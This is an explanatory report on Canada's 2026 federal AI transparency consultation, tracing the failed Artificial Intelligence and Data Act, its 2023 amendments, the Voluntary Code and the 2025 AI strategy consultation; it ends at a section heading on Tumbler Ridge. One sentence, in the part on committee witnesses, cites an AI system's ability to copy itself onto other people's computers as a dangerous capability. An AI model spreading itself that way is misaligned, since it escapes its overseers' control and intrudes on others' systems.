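# Canada's 2026 AI transparency consultation and the path to federal AI rules

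## What the consultation was and how Canada makes AI law

From 23 July to 23 September 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, held a public consultation on what companies and other organisations should disclose about their AI systems and the text, images, audio and video those systems generate. ISED published a discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), covering five areas, and took comments by email and through an anonymous survey. Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, announced the consultation, and the Government of Canada (2026) promised that feedback "will inform the government's next steps". ISED can issue guidance or a voluntary code based on the responses, but a new law needs a decision by cabinet and a vote in Parliament. AI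 for All, the national AI strategy of June 2026, commits the government to advancing work on transparency, but ISED wrote in the discussion paper that the strategy "does not predetermine the outcomes". The consultation covered whether the government should do anything more, and in what form.

Canada had no general AI statute when the consultation opened. Parliament never passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government proposed in 2022. Meanwhile, business use of AI had grown quickly. ISED cites Statistics Canada figures showing that 19.2% of companies in the second quarter of 2026 reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous twelve months, up from 12.2% a year earlier. In late July, Solomon asked Canadians in an online post what meaningful and practical transparency might look like, as Karadeglija reported in *Human or AI bot?* (2026).

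### What ISED means by transparency

ISED defines transparency broadly as the availability of information about AI systems, covering when someone is using one, how it works, and what it can and cannot do. The information may be a notice, an explanation, a disclosure or a report, and it may go to another company, a user or a government body. A confidential report to a regulator therefore counts as transparency.

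How much transparency is enough depends on who needs the information. A consumer typing to a customer service chatbot may only need to know that no human is answering. A worker whose employer uses an algorithmic tool to assess performance needs to know which factors the tool weighs and how to contest the result. Businesses buying an AI product want technical documentation on how the developer built it and how to use it, which would be useless to most consumers. A regulator or auditor may need access to the system's design and outputs, and a record of who made which decisions about it. Researchers and civil society groups want aggregate data on where organisations are deploying AI and what harms are emerging.

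ISED also concedes that transparency will not deal with every AI risk, but argues that disclosure supports informed choices and accountability and can help the government see where to intervene further.

ISED sorts those who could have a duty to disclose into three roles. Developers, such as a firm that trains a language model, build AI models and systems. Deployers, such as an insurer that builds the model into its claims process, put AI into the products, services and processes they offer or run. Users are the people and organisations that ultimately use the result. One company often has more than one role, as when a model developer also runs its own chatbot. Companies in different roles may also know little about each other's work, so a deployer may be unable to disclose something that only the developer knows.

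The three terms fit some situations poorly. When an employer uses an AI system to screen CVs, the employer is the deployer and probably also the user. The job applicant is not a user in any ordinary sense and may never come into contact with the system. ISED discusses people in the applicant's position but has no term for them.

### The tools available and the laws already in force

The government has several ways to get information from developers and deployers, and ISED expects to combine them. Legislation creates binding duties. Standards give companies a common technical method, and outside bodies can certify that a company follows it; the Standards Council of Canada already accredits organisations that do this for AI. Guidance and codes of conduct, such as the federal Voluntary Code of 2023 for advanced generative AI, set expectations without legal force. The government can also pay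 for research, as it does through the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), and it can choose to buy only from suppliers who meet its terms.

ISED has consulted before on AI measures short of a law. Its consultation on a code of practice for generative AI, summarized in *What We Heard*, led to the Voluntary Code.

Many existing laws also apply to AI. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) governs how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information, and the Privacy Act does the same for federal institutions. The Copyright Act protects creators' works, with exceptions. The Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination, and the Criminal Code covers fraud committed with a cloned voice. Among product safety laws, the Food and Drugs Act covers medical devices that contain AI, and the Motor Vehicle Safety Act covers cars. None of these statutes requires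 developers or deployers of generative AI to tell people that an image or text is AI-generated.

### From a discussion paper to a binding rule

A consultation comes early in the making of a federal law, and no later decision-maker has to follow it.

| Step | Who decides | Standing of the consultation's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of input | ISED | ISED has promised to publish one |
| Memorandum to Cabinet | The sponsoring minister, then cabinet | Cabinet may weigh the answers or set them aside |
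| Drafting of a bill | Department of Justice, on cabinet's instructions | Not binding |
| House of Commons: three readings and committee | Members of Parliament | Not binding, though a committee may call respondents as witnesses |
| Senate: three readings and committee | Senators | Not binding, with the same chance to testify |
| Royal assent | Governor General | Not binding |
| Regulations | Cabinet, or a minister or agency with power under the act | Not binding; the public can normally comment afresh on the draft |
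| Coming into force | Parliament in the act itself, or cabinet by order | Not binding |

The only step ISED has promised is a What We Heard report summarizing the comments. On the consultation's web page, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), the department set no date for the report and warned that it might use AI tools to process the comments if enough arrived. Past consultations give little guidance on timing. ISED closed a consultation on copyright and generative AI on 15 January 2024 and released the summary almost thirteen months later, on 11 February 2025, according to Khan (2025) in *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies*. The October 2025 consultation on the national AI strategy drew 64,600 responses to 26 questions, but its summary appeared the following February, after the department had run the submissions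 through language models from four companies. Michael Geist (2026) described that release as quiet in his commentary on the summary, *An Illusion of Consensus*.

If the minister then wants a law, the department writes a Memorandum to Cabinet, which seeks approval of the policy and sets out instructions for the drafters. Other departments comment on the memorandum, a cabinet committee reviews it, and the full cabinet must ratify the committee's report before Department of Justice lawyers draft the bill (Barnes, *The Legislative Process*, Library of Parliament, 2025). Under the Privy Council Office's *Cabinet Directive on Law-making* (1999), the memorandum should describe the public consultation, "if any", so cabinet can legislate without one. Cabinet can also consult the public and then decide against a bill.

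In the House of Commons, first reading only introduces the bill. Members debate its principle at second reading, when they cannot yet change the text, and then usually send it to a committee. Outsiders have their best chance to influence the bill at committee stage, when witnesses testify and members go through the bill clause by clause and propose amendments. According to the House of Commons' *Legislative Process*, once the House has approved the bill's principle and scope, committee amendments have to stay within them. If a bill dealt only with labels on AI-generated images, a committee probably could not add a duty to report AI incidents. A minister can avoid this restriction by sending the bill to committee before second reading.

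After committee, the bill goes to the report stage, where MPs have another chance to amend it, and then to third reading. The Senate then follows a similar process. If senators amend the bill, it returns to the Commons, and it cannot receive royal assent until both chambers have approved the same text.

An act may leave many details to regulations, which are binding laws made by cabinet, a minister or an agency under a power Parliament has expressly delegated. The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive* says that "matters of fundamental importance" should be in the bill so that parliamentarians can debate them. An act on AI transparency would probably set out who must disclose and to whom, and leave details such as the format of a label to regulations.

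Under the Government of Canada's *Policy on Regulatory Development*, regulators normally publish a draft regulation and an analysis of its expected effects in Part I of the Canada Gazette, the government's official newspaper. The public usually has 30 days to comment, but the minimum is 70 days for new technical regulations that may significantly affect international trade. A labelling rule that bound foreign AI companies could plausibly qualify. The final text appears in Part II. Regulators can also incorporate an outside technical standard into a regulation by reference, which makes a previously voluntary standard legally binding on the companies the regulation covers.

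An act may not take effect as soon as Parliament passes it. It can set its own starting date or leave the date to a cabinet order; if it does neither, it takes effect on royal assent. Some acts have waited decades, so Parliament passed the Statutes Repeal Act, under which, Barnes explains, legislation lapses if it has not come into force within ten years of assent. AI rules already before Parliament may also be delayed. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, his submission to the consultation, Geist (2026) argued that Bill C-36, the government's privacy reform, was unlikely to improve transparency about automated decisions before at least 2030.

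### Federal and provincial powers

All of this assumes that Parliament has the power to make the rule. The Constitution Act, 1867 divides lawmaking between Parliament and the provinces and does not mention AI. Both can legislate on AI as long as each relies on a power it has.

Parliament's main routes are trade and criminal law. Brideau, Brosseau and Lowenger (2022), in *The Distribution of Legislative Powers*, explain that courts have confined the trade power to two areas: trade across provincial or national borders, and commercial matters that affect the entire country. For a law of the second kind, the Supreme Court looks at five things:

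- whether the law is part of a general regulatory scheme;
- whether a regulatory agency oversees that scheme;
- whether it concerns trade as a whole, as opposed to one industry;
- whether the provinces, even acting together, would lack the constitutional power to enact it;
- whether leaving out one province would undermine the scheme elsewhere.

Courts weigh these factors case by case, and a law that meets some of them may still be invalid. The third factor would give fair support to a disclosure duty on every company that sells AI systems in Canada, but less to a rule aimed only at recruitment software.

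A criminal law needs a prohibition, a penalty, and a purpose such as security, health or public order. These requirements suit a ban on malicious deepfakes better than a continuing duty to publish technical documentation. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Anchoring AI legislation in criminal law puts it in a ‘precarious position’*, University of Toronto researchers raised a similar concern about AIDA, which relied on both powers. They argued that this choice could make federal AI regulation less effective.

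The federal and provincial governments also both make privacy law. PIPEDA covers personal information in commerce, and the Privacy Act covers federal institutions, while provinces can set rules for their own public bodies. Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act similarly requires AI accountability frameworks in the province's public sector.

The provinces have power over "property and civil rights", which courts have read broadly to include contracts, consumer protection, the professions and most employment. Provincial rules can also apply to businesses that Parliament regulates. For example, the Supreme Court has held that parts of Quebec's Consumer Protection Act apply to banks. A bank's customer service chatbot might therefore have to satisfy both federal and provincial disclosure rules.

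Ontario, for example, has used this power to regulate AI in hiring. Since 1 January 2026, employers with 25 or more employees must state in public job postings if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The employer remains responsible for this disclosure even when a recruiting firm does the screening. The rule does not cover postings open only to existing staff, or the provincial Crown and its agencies. A corporation that breaks the rules can be fined up to $100,000 on a first conviction and up to $500,000 on a third.

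To meet the disclosure requirement, employers need only state that they use AI, without describing the system or how they use it, according to the Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*. Applicants learn that software may assess their applications, but not what criteria it uses or how to challenge the result. That is perhaps half of what they need by the standard ISED sketches for workers.

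Ontario's disclosure rule, which may require only one sentence in a job advertisement, also gives some idea of how long such rules can take to come into force. The Working for Workers Four Act received royal assent on 21 March 2024, but its job-posting provisions had to wait for a separate proclamation, as Levy and Verlint note in *Bill 149, Working for Workers Four Act, 2023 Introduced for First Reading*. The province made the supporting regulation, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 476/24* (2024), that November. Employers did not have to comply until more than 21 months after assent.

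The duty also binds only provincially regulated employers. Banks, airlines and broadcasters come under federal labour law, so someone applying to a large retailer in Toronto can rely on the duty, but someone applying to a bank there cannot. Parliament could write a matching rule for the employers it regulates, but its labour power would not let it extend that rule to the retailer, or to most other workplaces in the provinces that have no such law.

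## 2022 to January 2025: the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and why it never became law

Before 2026 the federal government had tried once to pass a general law on AI, which would have required far more of employers than a sentence in a job advertisement. On 16 June 2022 François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced Bill C-27, which combined new privacy rules to replace those in PIPEDA, a tribunal for privacy penalties, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill died in committee in January 2025. It still matters to the 2026 consultation because by late 2023 the government had drafted legal text for four of the five areas ISED later asked about: identifying AI-generated content, telling people when they are talking to an AI system, publishing information about systems, and reporting serious incidents. The draft had no equivalent provisions for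 the fifth area, AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

### What the bill required

AIDA covered AI systems that companies built, sold or ran in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It did not apply to federal institutions, or to products and services controlled by the defence minister or the heads of Canada's intelligence agencies. Most of its duties concerned "high-impact" systems, but the bill left cabinet to set the criteria for that term in regulations that did not yet exist.

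According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the bill would have required a company responsible for an AI system to determine whether the system was high-impact. If it was, the company would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and of "biased output", and check that those measures worked. Harm meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss to an individual. Biased output meant content or decisions that disadvantaged someone, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex or disability.

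Anyone who sold or ran a high-impact system would also have had to publish a plain-language description of it on a public website. The description would have covered how the system was used, the kinds of content, decisions, recommendations or predictions it produced, and what the company was doing to address the risks. If the system caused material harm, or was likely to, the company would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible. Cabinet would also have defined "material harm" by regulation.

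The industry minister would have enforced these duties. The minister could order a company to hand over records, to carry out an audit or pay an independent auditor for one, and to fix the problems the audit found. If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or supplying it. The minister could also appoint a senior official in the department as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate most of these powers. ISED's *Bill C-27 summary* described the commissioner's job as supporting the minister.

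A company that broke its duties under AIDA could have been fined up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, if convicted on indictment, the more serious form of prosecution. On summary conviction, the maximum was $5 million or 2%. A company could have defended itself by showing that it had exercised due diligence. AIDA also allowed for administrative penalties, which need no prosecution, but cabinet would have had to set them up by regulation.

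The bill added three criminal offences, separate from the regulatory duties:

- using personal information to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that someone had obtained it illegally;
- supplying a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about it, if the harm then occurred;
- supplying a system with intent to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, if the loss then occurred.

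For these offences, the maximum fine for a company rose to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

### A hiring screener under AIDA

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and a retailer with stores in several provinces uses it to decide whom to interview. Both would have had to work out whether the tool was high-impact, which the bill did not settle. The best indication came nine months later, on 13 March 2023, when ISED released a companion document to the bill, as Thompson reported in *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law* (2023). The text, archived as AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, includes job screening among the systems "of interest to the Government". This strongly suggested that the tool would count as high-impact,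 but the document had no legal force.

If the regulations had covered the tool, the software company would have had to deal with bias before selling it, for example by testing whether the tool ranked women below men with similar experience. Both companies would have had to keep records describing their measures in general terms. Job applicants would not have seen those records, but the minister could have ordered the companies to produce them.

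Applicants could have consulted two web pages, one from the software company explaining the tool's intended use and safeguards, and one from the retailer explaining how it used the rankings. An applicant who knew where to look could have learned that software ranked CVs and, roughly, what the two companies were doing about bias. AIDA did not require the retailer to tell applicants that its page existed, to explain why the tool had ranked someone low, or to offer a way to challenge the ranking. The privacy part of Bill C-27 would have given people a right to ask for an explanation of some automated decisions, but for job applicants it applied only to federally regulated employers such as banks, so a retail applicant would not have had that right.

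If the tool had turned out to be screening out women, that bias alone would not have required the companies to notify the minister. The duty depended on material harm, so they would have had to decide whether a lost chance at an interview was an economic loss, and whether it was large enough to be material, using a definition cabinet had yet to write. Any report would have gone to the minister, who could publish information about a company's breach of the act but did not have to, and could not include confidential business information.

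ISED argued in the companion document that Canada needed AIDA partly because people may never find out that an AI system discriminated against them, and so cannot complain to a human rights commission. AIDA would have made companies look for bias in the hiring screener themselves and let the minister check, but it would have done little to help a rejected applicant discover that bias.

### The amendments of November 2023

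Champagne told the Commons industry committee on 26 September 2023 that the government was prepared to amend AIDA, and two days later the members asked for the drafts. He sent the AIDA text on 28 November, when the committee had already been hearing witnesses on the bill for weeks. In the annexes to his letter, ISED (2023) proposed to replace the missing criteria with a schedule of seven classes of use. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of them:

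- employment decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal;
- decisions on whether to provide a service to someone, at what cost and with what priority;
- identifying people from biometric data, except to authenticate them with their consent, or using such data to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
- moderating or ranking content on search engines and social media;
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which Health Canada already regulates;
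- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
- police work and other law enforcement.

Cabinet could still add, change or remove a class by regulation, after weighing factors such as the severity of the possible harm and whether another law already dealt with it. But the software company in the example could now have learned from the act itself that its tool was covered.

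Other amendments dealt with chatbots and generative AI, which had become far more prominent since the bill's first reading, five months before ChatGPT came out. Under a new section 6, if people could reasonably mistake an AI system for a human, its operator would have had to make sure they were told promptly and clearly that it was AI. This would have applied to every AI system AIDA covered, high-impact or not. A company selling a talking toy could have put the notice on the toy or its packaging.

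The amendments would also have created duties for "general-purpose" systems, such as ChatGPT, that are designed to be used in many fields or adapted for them. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess the system's foreseeable adverse impacts, test its safeguards, and have a qualified third party assess whether the company had complied. The company would also have had to prepare a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks, and publish it if the system was open to the public.

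If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company had to make "best efforts" to ensure that people could recognize the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free, publicly available software. An invisible watermark could satisfy this standard if anyone could check for it free of charge. ISED said it chose "best efforts" because watermarking was still "a work in progress", and that it would update the requirements by regulation as the technology improved. The duty applied only to general-purpose systems, so a tool built solely to clone voices might not have been covered. It also applied only to the company that released the system, not to the person who posted a fake video or the platform that carried it.

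The amendments also changed incident reporting. They required an operator to investigate if it had reason to suspect that a high-impact or general-purpose system had caused serious harm, or that the system's safeguards against such harm were not working. If the suspicion proved right, the operator had to report to the commissioner and stop the system until it had better safeguards. ISED intended this to include near misses, in which people escaped serious harm only through luck or someone else's intervention.

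For most systems the amendments meant more disclosure. For the hiring screener the result was mixed, as a comparison of the two versions shows.

| Information about the hiring screener | Original bill, June 2022 | With the amendments of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AIDA covers it | Unknown until cabinet makes regulations | Yes; employment is a listed class |
| The software company's description | On a public website | In a manual for the retailer |
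| The retailer's description | On a public website | On a public website |
| Individual notice to applicants | None | None, unless they deal with a chatbot they could mistake for a person |
| Report of harm | To the minister, for material harm | To the commissioner, for serious harm |
| Audit report | To the minister | To the commissioner |

The original section 11 would have required both the software company supplying an AI system and the system's operator to publish a description of it online. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), which merges the old and new wording, shows that the amended section required this only of the operator. The supplier would instead have written a manual for its customers. A manual suits a retailer that needs technical detail, but a researcher comparing hiring tools across the market would have had to piece the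 information together from individual employers' websites.

The threshold for reporting probably rose too. Neither version defined "serious harm", but ISED gave death and bodily harm as its examples. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of women might never have met that standard. The amendments focused more on chatbots and physical danger, and were less suited to discrimination in hiring, which ISED had used to make the case for the act.

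### The objections and the government's replies

During the second-reading debate in March 2023, an MP complained that the bill defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria for a high-impact system, and left the criteria to regulations. "When will we know what the bill means?" the MP asked (transcript on openparliament.ca). ISED replied in the companion document that regulations would let it identify systems precisely, stay consistent with the European Union's AI Act, and update the rules as the technology changed. In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, Sookman (2023) called the document "information and marketing" and argued that it left the fundamental criticisms unanswered.

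The critics were largely right about this in the 2022 bill. It left its own scope to regulations, although under cabinet's directive on law-making something so fundamental belonged in the bill itself. The seven classes fixed most of this, but they came late. When Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor, testified in October 2023, the list existed only in what he called "essentially a memo from the minister", according to openparliament.ca. The amended text still relied on regulations for what a risk assessment, human oversight or an operating manual had to contain. The software company would have known that AIDA covered its tool, but not how much testing for bias was enough.

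After the government published a list, witnesses disagreed about what belonged on it. One welcomed the amendments but wanted the list to cover dangerous capabilities as well as uses, such as a system's ability to copy itself onto other people's computers, according to openparliament.ca. The Canadian Bankers Association instead wanted risk thresholds within each class, so that low-risk uses would not face the same duties as dangerous ones. ISED replied that the duties would scale with the risk, and that a low-risk use would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". The principle is reasonable, but banks would have had to wait for the regulations to learn how it worked.

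The government also faced criticism over consultation. The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, described the failure to engage people meaningfully as a problem common to all its other concerns in its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), and urged more attention to marginalized communities. A witness before the House of Commons committee made a similar case that December, arguing that public participation would help innovation.

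The government mostly answered by promising to consult later. In the companion document, ISED planned six months of consultation on the regulations after royal assent, twelve months to draft them, three months of consultation on the drafts and three more before they took effect, so AIDA would not have applied to anyone for at least two years after royal assent. In his letter, Champagne also thanked stakeholders for their extensive feedback since the bill's introduction, and the amendments show that ISED used it. None of this addressed the complaint about what happened before June 2022. By the time the public could comment, the government had already decided who would regulate AI and what would count as harm, and a consultation on regulations could not change those parts of the act.

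Critics objected to the choice of regulator because ISED also promotes Canada's AI industry. A minister who wanted AI companies to invest in Canada would have decided when to investigate them. ISED argued in the companion document that because AI regulation was new, policy and enforcement needed to develop together under one minister. It added that prosecutors, not the minister, would decide whether to bring charges.

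The amendments of November 2023 answered this objection much better than the reply in March had, but they did not fully separate the two roles. They would have given the commissioner the power to order audits, enter business premises and test AI systems, and would have required a public report every year. The minister could have asked for an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Yet the commissioner would still have been an official in the minister's department, and only the minister could have ordered a company to fix a problem or withdraw a system. If the minister had never appointed a commissioner, the minister would have exercised the commissioner's powers as well. The Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, has a seven-year term and reports to Parliament.

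Other critics focused on harm to groups. AIDA defined harm as harm to an individual, which left out damage to a community or an election when no one person could show a loss. Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* reported that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association made 23 recommendations on Bill C-27, including stronger protection for privacy and equality. ISED answered that many people in a group can suffer the same individual harm, and that the rules on biased output would make AIDA the first Canadian legal framework to address systemic bias in commercial AI.

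That covers the hiring screener well enough, since a tool that disadvantages women is biased on a prohibited ground, but not a flood of fake political videos. The amendments addressed such videos only indirectly, by requiring AI output to be recognizable and by listing social media ranking as a high-impact use. They also required cabinet to consider effects on "any other aspect of Canadian society" before changing the list of high-impact uses. But the definition of harm stayed the same, so harm to society could help bring a system under the act, but companies would not have had to assess that harm once the system was covered.

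Critics also complained that AIDA exempted the government's own use of AI. ISED pointed to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy that already binds federal institutions, and said AIDA would apply to commercial systems sold to police forces, courts and hospitals. A police service that bought a facial recognition tool would therefore have received a manual from a regulated supplier, while a federal agency that built its own tool would have been subject only to the internal policy.

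ISED also had to reassure small companies that they could afford to comply. Its companion document said that they would not need the same governance structures as large companies, that they would get help, and that the first years would focus on education before enforcement. The amendments would have written part of this into the act by letting a company fit its written accountability framework, which set out staff roles and risk policies, to its size and by requiring the commissioner to consider size when enforcing the act.

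A five-person company releasing a general-purpose system would have needed a third-party assessment, just as Google would. The maximum fine was the greater of $10 million and 3% of revenue, so a company with revenue of $1 million faced the same $10 million ceiling as one with revenue of $300 million. A court would presumably have fined a small company much less, but small companies had only ISED's assurance of this.

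### How the bill ended

Bill C-27 moved slowly from the start. The House did not finish second reading until 24 April 2023, ten months after the bill's introduction. MPs approved it that day in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. According to openparliament.ca, the Conservatives voted against it in the first vote, while the Liberals, the Bloc Québécois, the NDP and the Greens voted in favour. The committee began its study five months later.

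The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) lists 34 committee meetings on the bill, the last on 26 September 2024. Members considered the privacy part first and never reached a vote on AIDA or on Champagne's amendments to it. Because AIDA was in the same bill as a full rewrite of privacy law, disputes about the privacy tribunal delayed the AI rules.

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. Prorogation ends a session, along with any government bills that have not passed. Bill C-27 was still in committee, so it did not become law, as openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) records. Prorogation was the immediate cause, but the bill had been before Parliament for more than two and a half years and had not reached the Senate.

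The Online Harms Act, Bill C-63, lapsed the same day, still at second reading after being introduced in February 2024. It would have required large social media services to publish plans for reducing users' exposure to harmful content, including sexual deepfakes posted without consent, and to label harmful posts that bots had artificially spread. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-36 to succeed the privacy part of Bill C-27, and Bill C-34 to succeed Bill C-63. It had not proposed a successor to AIDA when the transparency consultation opened that July.

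### The Voluntary Code

What remained was a measure the government had meant as a stopgap. On 27 September 2023, the day after his committee appearance, Champagne launched the Voluntary Code, which companies could follow until AIDA took effect. It contains four main commitments on transparency:

- developers publish information on what a publicly available system can and cannot do;
- developers provide a reliable and free way to detect the system's output, starting with audio and video, for example through watermarks;
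- developers describe the types of data they used to train the system and their measures against its risks;
- companies that run a system clearly identify it as AI if people could mistake it for a human.

Two months later, the amendments to AIDA included three of these commitments as legal duties, but not the one on training data. Companies would have had to keep records about their data, but to publish information about it only if a later regulation required it. The Code therefore provides for more public disclosure about training data than the proposed law did.

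But nobody can enforce the Code. A company that signs and then ignores it faces no fine, audit or order, and has no duty to report on its progress. Companies can also decline to sign. The first signatories included Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, along with BlackBerry, OpenText and Telus, and IBM joined that December. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which develop some of the most widely used generative AI systems, did not sign at the launch. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, publicly refused to support the Code, saying that Canada needed more builders and fewer referees.

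ISED has since published an implementation guide for managers of AI systems. GCcollab, a wiki for public servants and their partners, lists the guide next to the Code. The commitments appear unchanged. In its July 2026 discussion paper, ISED cited the Code under its 2023 title as current guidance on managing AI risks and mentioned no revision.

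## January 2025 to June 2026: from one AI law to a strategy and targeted rules

After Bill C-27 failed, a new government had to decide whether to try again. Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025, won the election on 28 April, and in May appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Over the following year, Solomon gave up on a single wide-ranging AI law. The government instead wrote a national strategy and turned to narrower legislation on privacy, online safety, deepfakes and elections. The July 2026 consultation came from one sentence in that strategy.

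### Solomon's case against another AIDA

Solomon explained his approach on 10 June 2025 in his first speech as minister, at an Ottawa event organized by the think tank Canada 2020. He said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and do more to benefit economically from AI. His own regulatory work would focus on data protection and privacy, according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. He said Bill C-27 was "not gone", but that the government had to re-examine it.

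Later that month, at Toronto Tech Week, he said more firmly that the government would not revive AIDA, though it might carry parts of it into a new framework. He wanted that framework to be "light, tight, [and] right", according to BetaKit's *"Light, tight, right" regulation*. He also told executives and investors that week that "we can't have no regulation and have the Wild West," The Logic reported.

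His main argument was that Canada could not regulate AI by itself. He said in the June speech that the United States and China had "no desire to buy into any constraint or regulation", so a purely Canadian solution would be a "waste of time". In BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*, he also warned that laws holding back innovation could cause a "terrible productivity loss", and claimed that wider use of AI could raise Canada's GDP by up to 8%. BetaKit contrasted that figure with a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 7,000 workplaces, which found only limited productivity gains from chatbots. Solomon preferred to wait for the courts on copyright.

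The international climate had changed since 2022. The Trudeau government had modelled its bill on the European Union's AI Act, but by May 2025 Geist (2025) thought Europe's hopes that other countries would copy the act were fading, while the Trump administration put growth ahead of restrictions. He added that many privacy and AI experts would doubt that light regulation works. Trade was also a concern. Carney dropped a tax on large digital companies to avoid stalling negotiations with Washington, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws as experts warn Canada is behind*. A disclosure rule that fell mostly on American AI companies could plausibly have started another dispute.

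Solomon's audiences applauded him, but Canadian industry was not fully united behind him. The Council of Canadian Innovators, a technology lobby group, welcomed the speech but cautioned that Canada would gain more from selling AI than from adopting it. Mike Murchison runs Ada, a customer service AI company that Solomon had held up as an example. He wanted the government to bring back Bill C-27, with measures to widen access to AI as well as control its risks, and stricter transparency requirements for the government's own systems. Around the end of Solomon's first year, people in the sector told Global News that they found it hard to make long-term plans without knowing what regulation to expect. "We are still waiting for the signal," said Julien Billot, who heads Scale AI, a federally funded group that promotes business adoption of AI.

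Yoshua Bengio, the Université de Montréal computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, warned that autumn that if business continued as usual, there was a significant chance "that we will be eaten alive politically, economically, and militarily".

Solomon had also mocked the idea of going into "a little black box", consulting 5,000 people and coming out with a Canadian solution. Less than four months after the speech, his department opened a consultation that would draw more than twice that number. AIDA's problem had been closer to too little consultation than too much. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, found in public records that the Trudeau government had consulted 216 businesses and industry groups on Bill C-27, but only 28 academic organizations and nine civil society groups.

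### The October 2025 consultation

ISED ran the consultation on a new AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. It asked 26 questions on eight themes, mostly about research, investment, adoption, skills and infrastructure. Three questions dealt with safety and public trust, including one about which "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms" Canada needed, but none of the 26 mentioned transparency.

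More than 11,300 people and organizations answered online, and ISED also received almost 300 policy papers and letters. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes the consultation as the largest in the department's history. ISED published this summary on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Insights from National AI Strategy Consultation* (2026). The respondents were not a cross-section of the country, however. Of the 1,860 who named their sector, 35% worked in information technology. Only 7.6% of those who gave their organization's location were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

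Respondents raised transparency anyway, asking for clear disclosures about the use of AI, independent audits, and certification standards based on a system's risk. The government bodies among them called for mandatory transparency and independent oversight. ISED gave no figures for how many respondents wanted each measure, so its summary doesn't show how widespread the demand was.

Alongside the public consultation, Solomon appointed a task force of experts to consult their peers and advise on the same eight themes. It had 26 members at launch, according to CPA Ontario's *Light, Tight, Right* (2025), and 28 by the end. They produced 32 reports because some members contributed more than one, according to the department's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*. Several reports proposed public dashboards, trust labels and independent auditing platforms to monitor how organizations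 use AI. Others proposed frameworks for reporting security incidents.

Only four members worked on safety and public trust: an engineering dean, the head of a research centre on media and democracy, a student of law and business, and the chief AI officer of Cohere, which had signed the Voluntary Code. Industry experience is useful in writing disclosure rules, but those rules would probably bind Cohere.

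Critics objected to the consultation's speed and the task force's membership. Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa law professor, pointed out that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and individuals with full workloads. The government had expected the task force to consult and report within a month but did not publish its reports until February, and the public got no extension. Scassa recounts in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the original task force had no Black members, even though biased AI systems can harm Black Canadians in particular. After a large group of Black academics protested in a letter to Solomon, Carney and the other party leaders, the government added a Black law student.

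Civil society groups and individuals wrote an open letter demanding a later deadline and a more representative task force. They said the survey steered people towards particular answers and that they would boycott it. They then set up their own People's Consultation on AI, which took submissions until 15 March 2026. In BetaKit (2026), the AI governance researcher Blair Attard-Frost called the government's methods exclusionary and unclear. ISED did not mention the controversy in the summary, but the boycott probably affected what the summary contained, since the people most likely to ask for binding rules were among those who stayed away.

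The summary also caused an argument. Human reviewers had checked how the language models sorted the responses, and ISED used some of the generated text in the summary. Geist ran the task force reports through two other models, got different results, and accused the department of softening the findings to suggest agreement. Scassa noticed a similar shift within the summary. The section on public trust includes demands for "strict regulation, penalties for non-compliance", but the conclusion describes a "general consensus" on certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy. She called this a "rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably already heading.

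Scassa overstates this slightly, because the conclusion also lists strict liability laws among the security measures people wanted. But four months later the government did promise certification and literacy programs, with no new penalties specific to AI. She also credited ISED for publishing the raw responses and all 32 reports at once. Nobody outside the department could have checked its account without them.

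### Tumbler Ridge and what OpenAI knew

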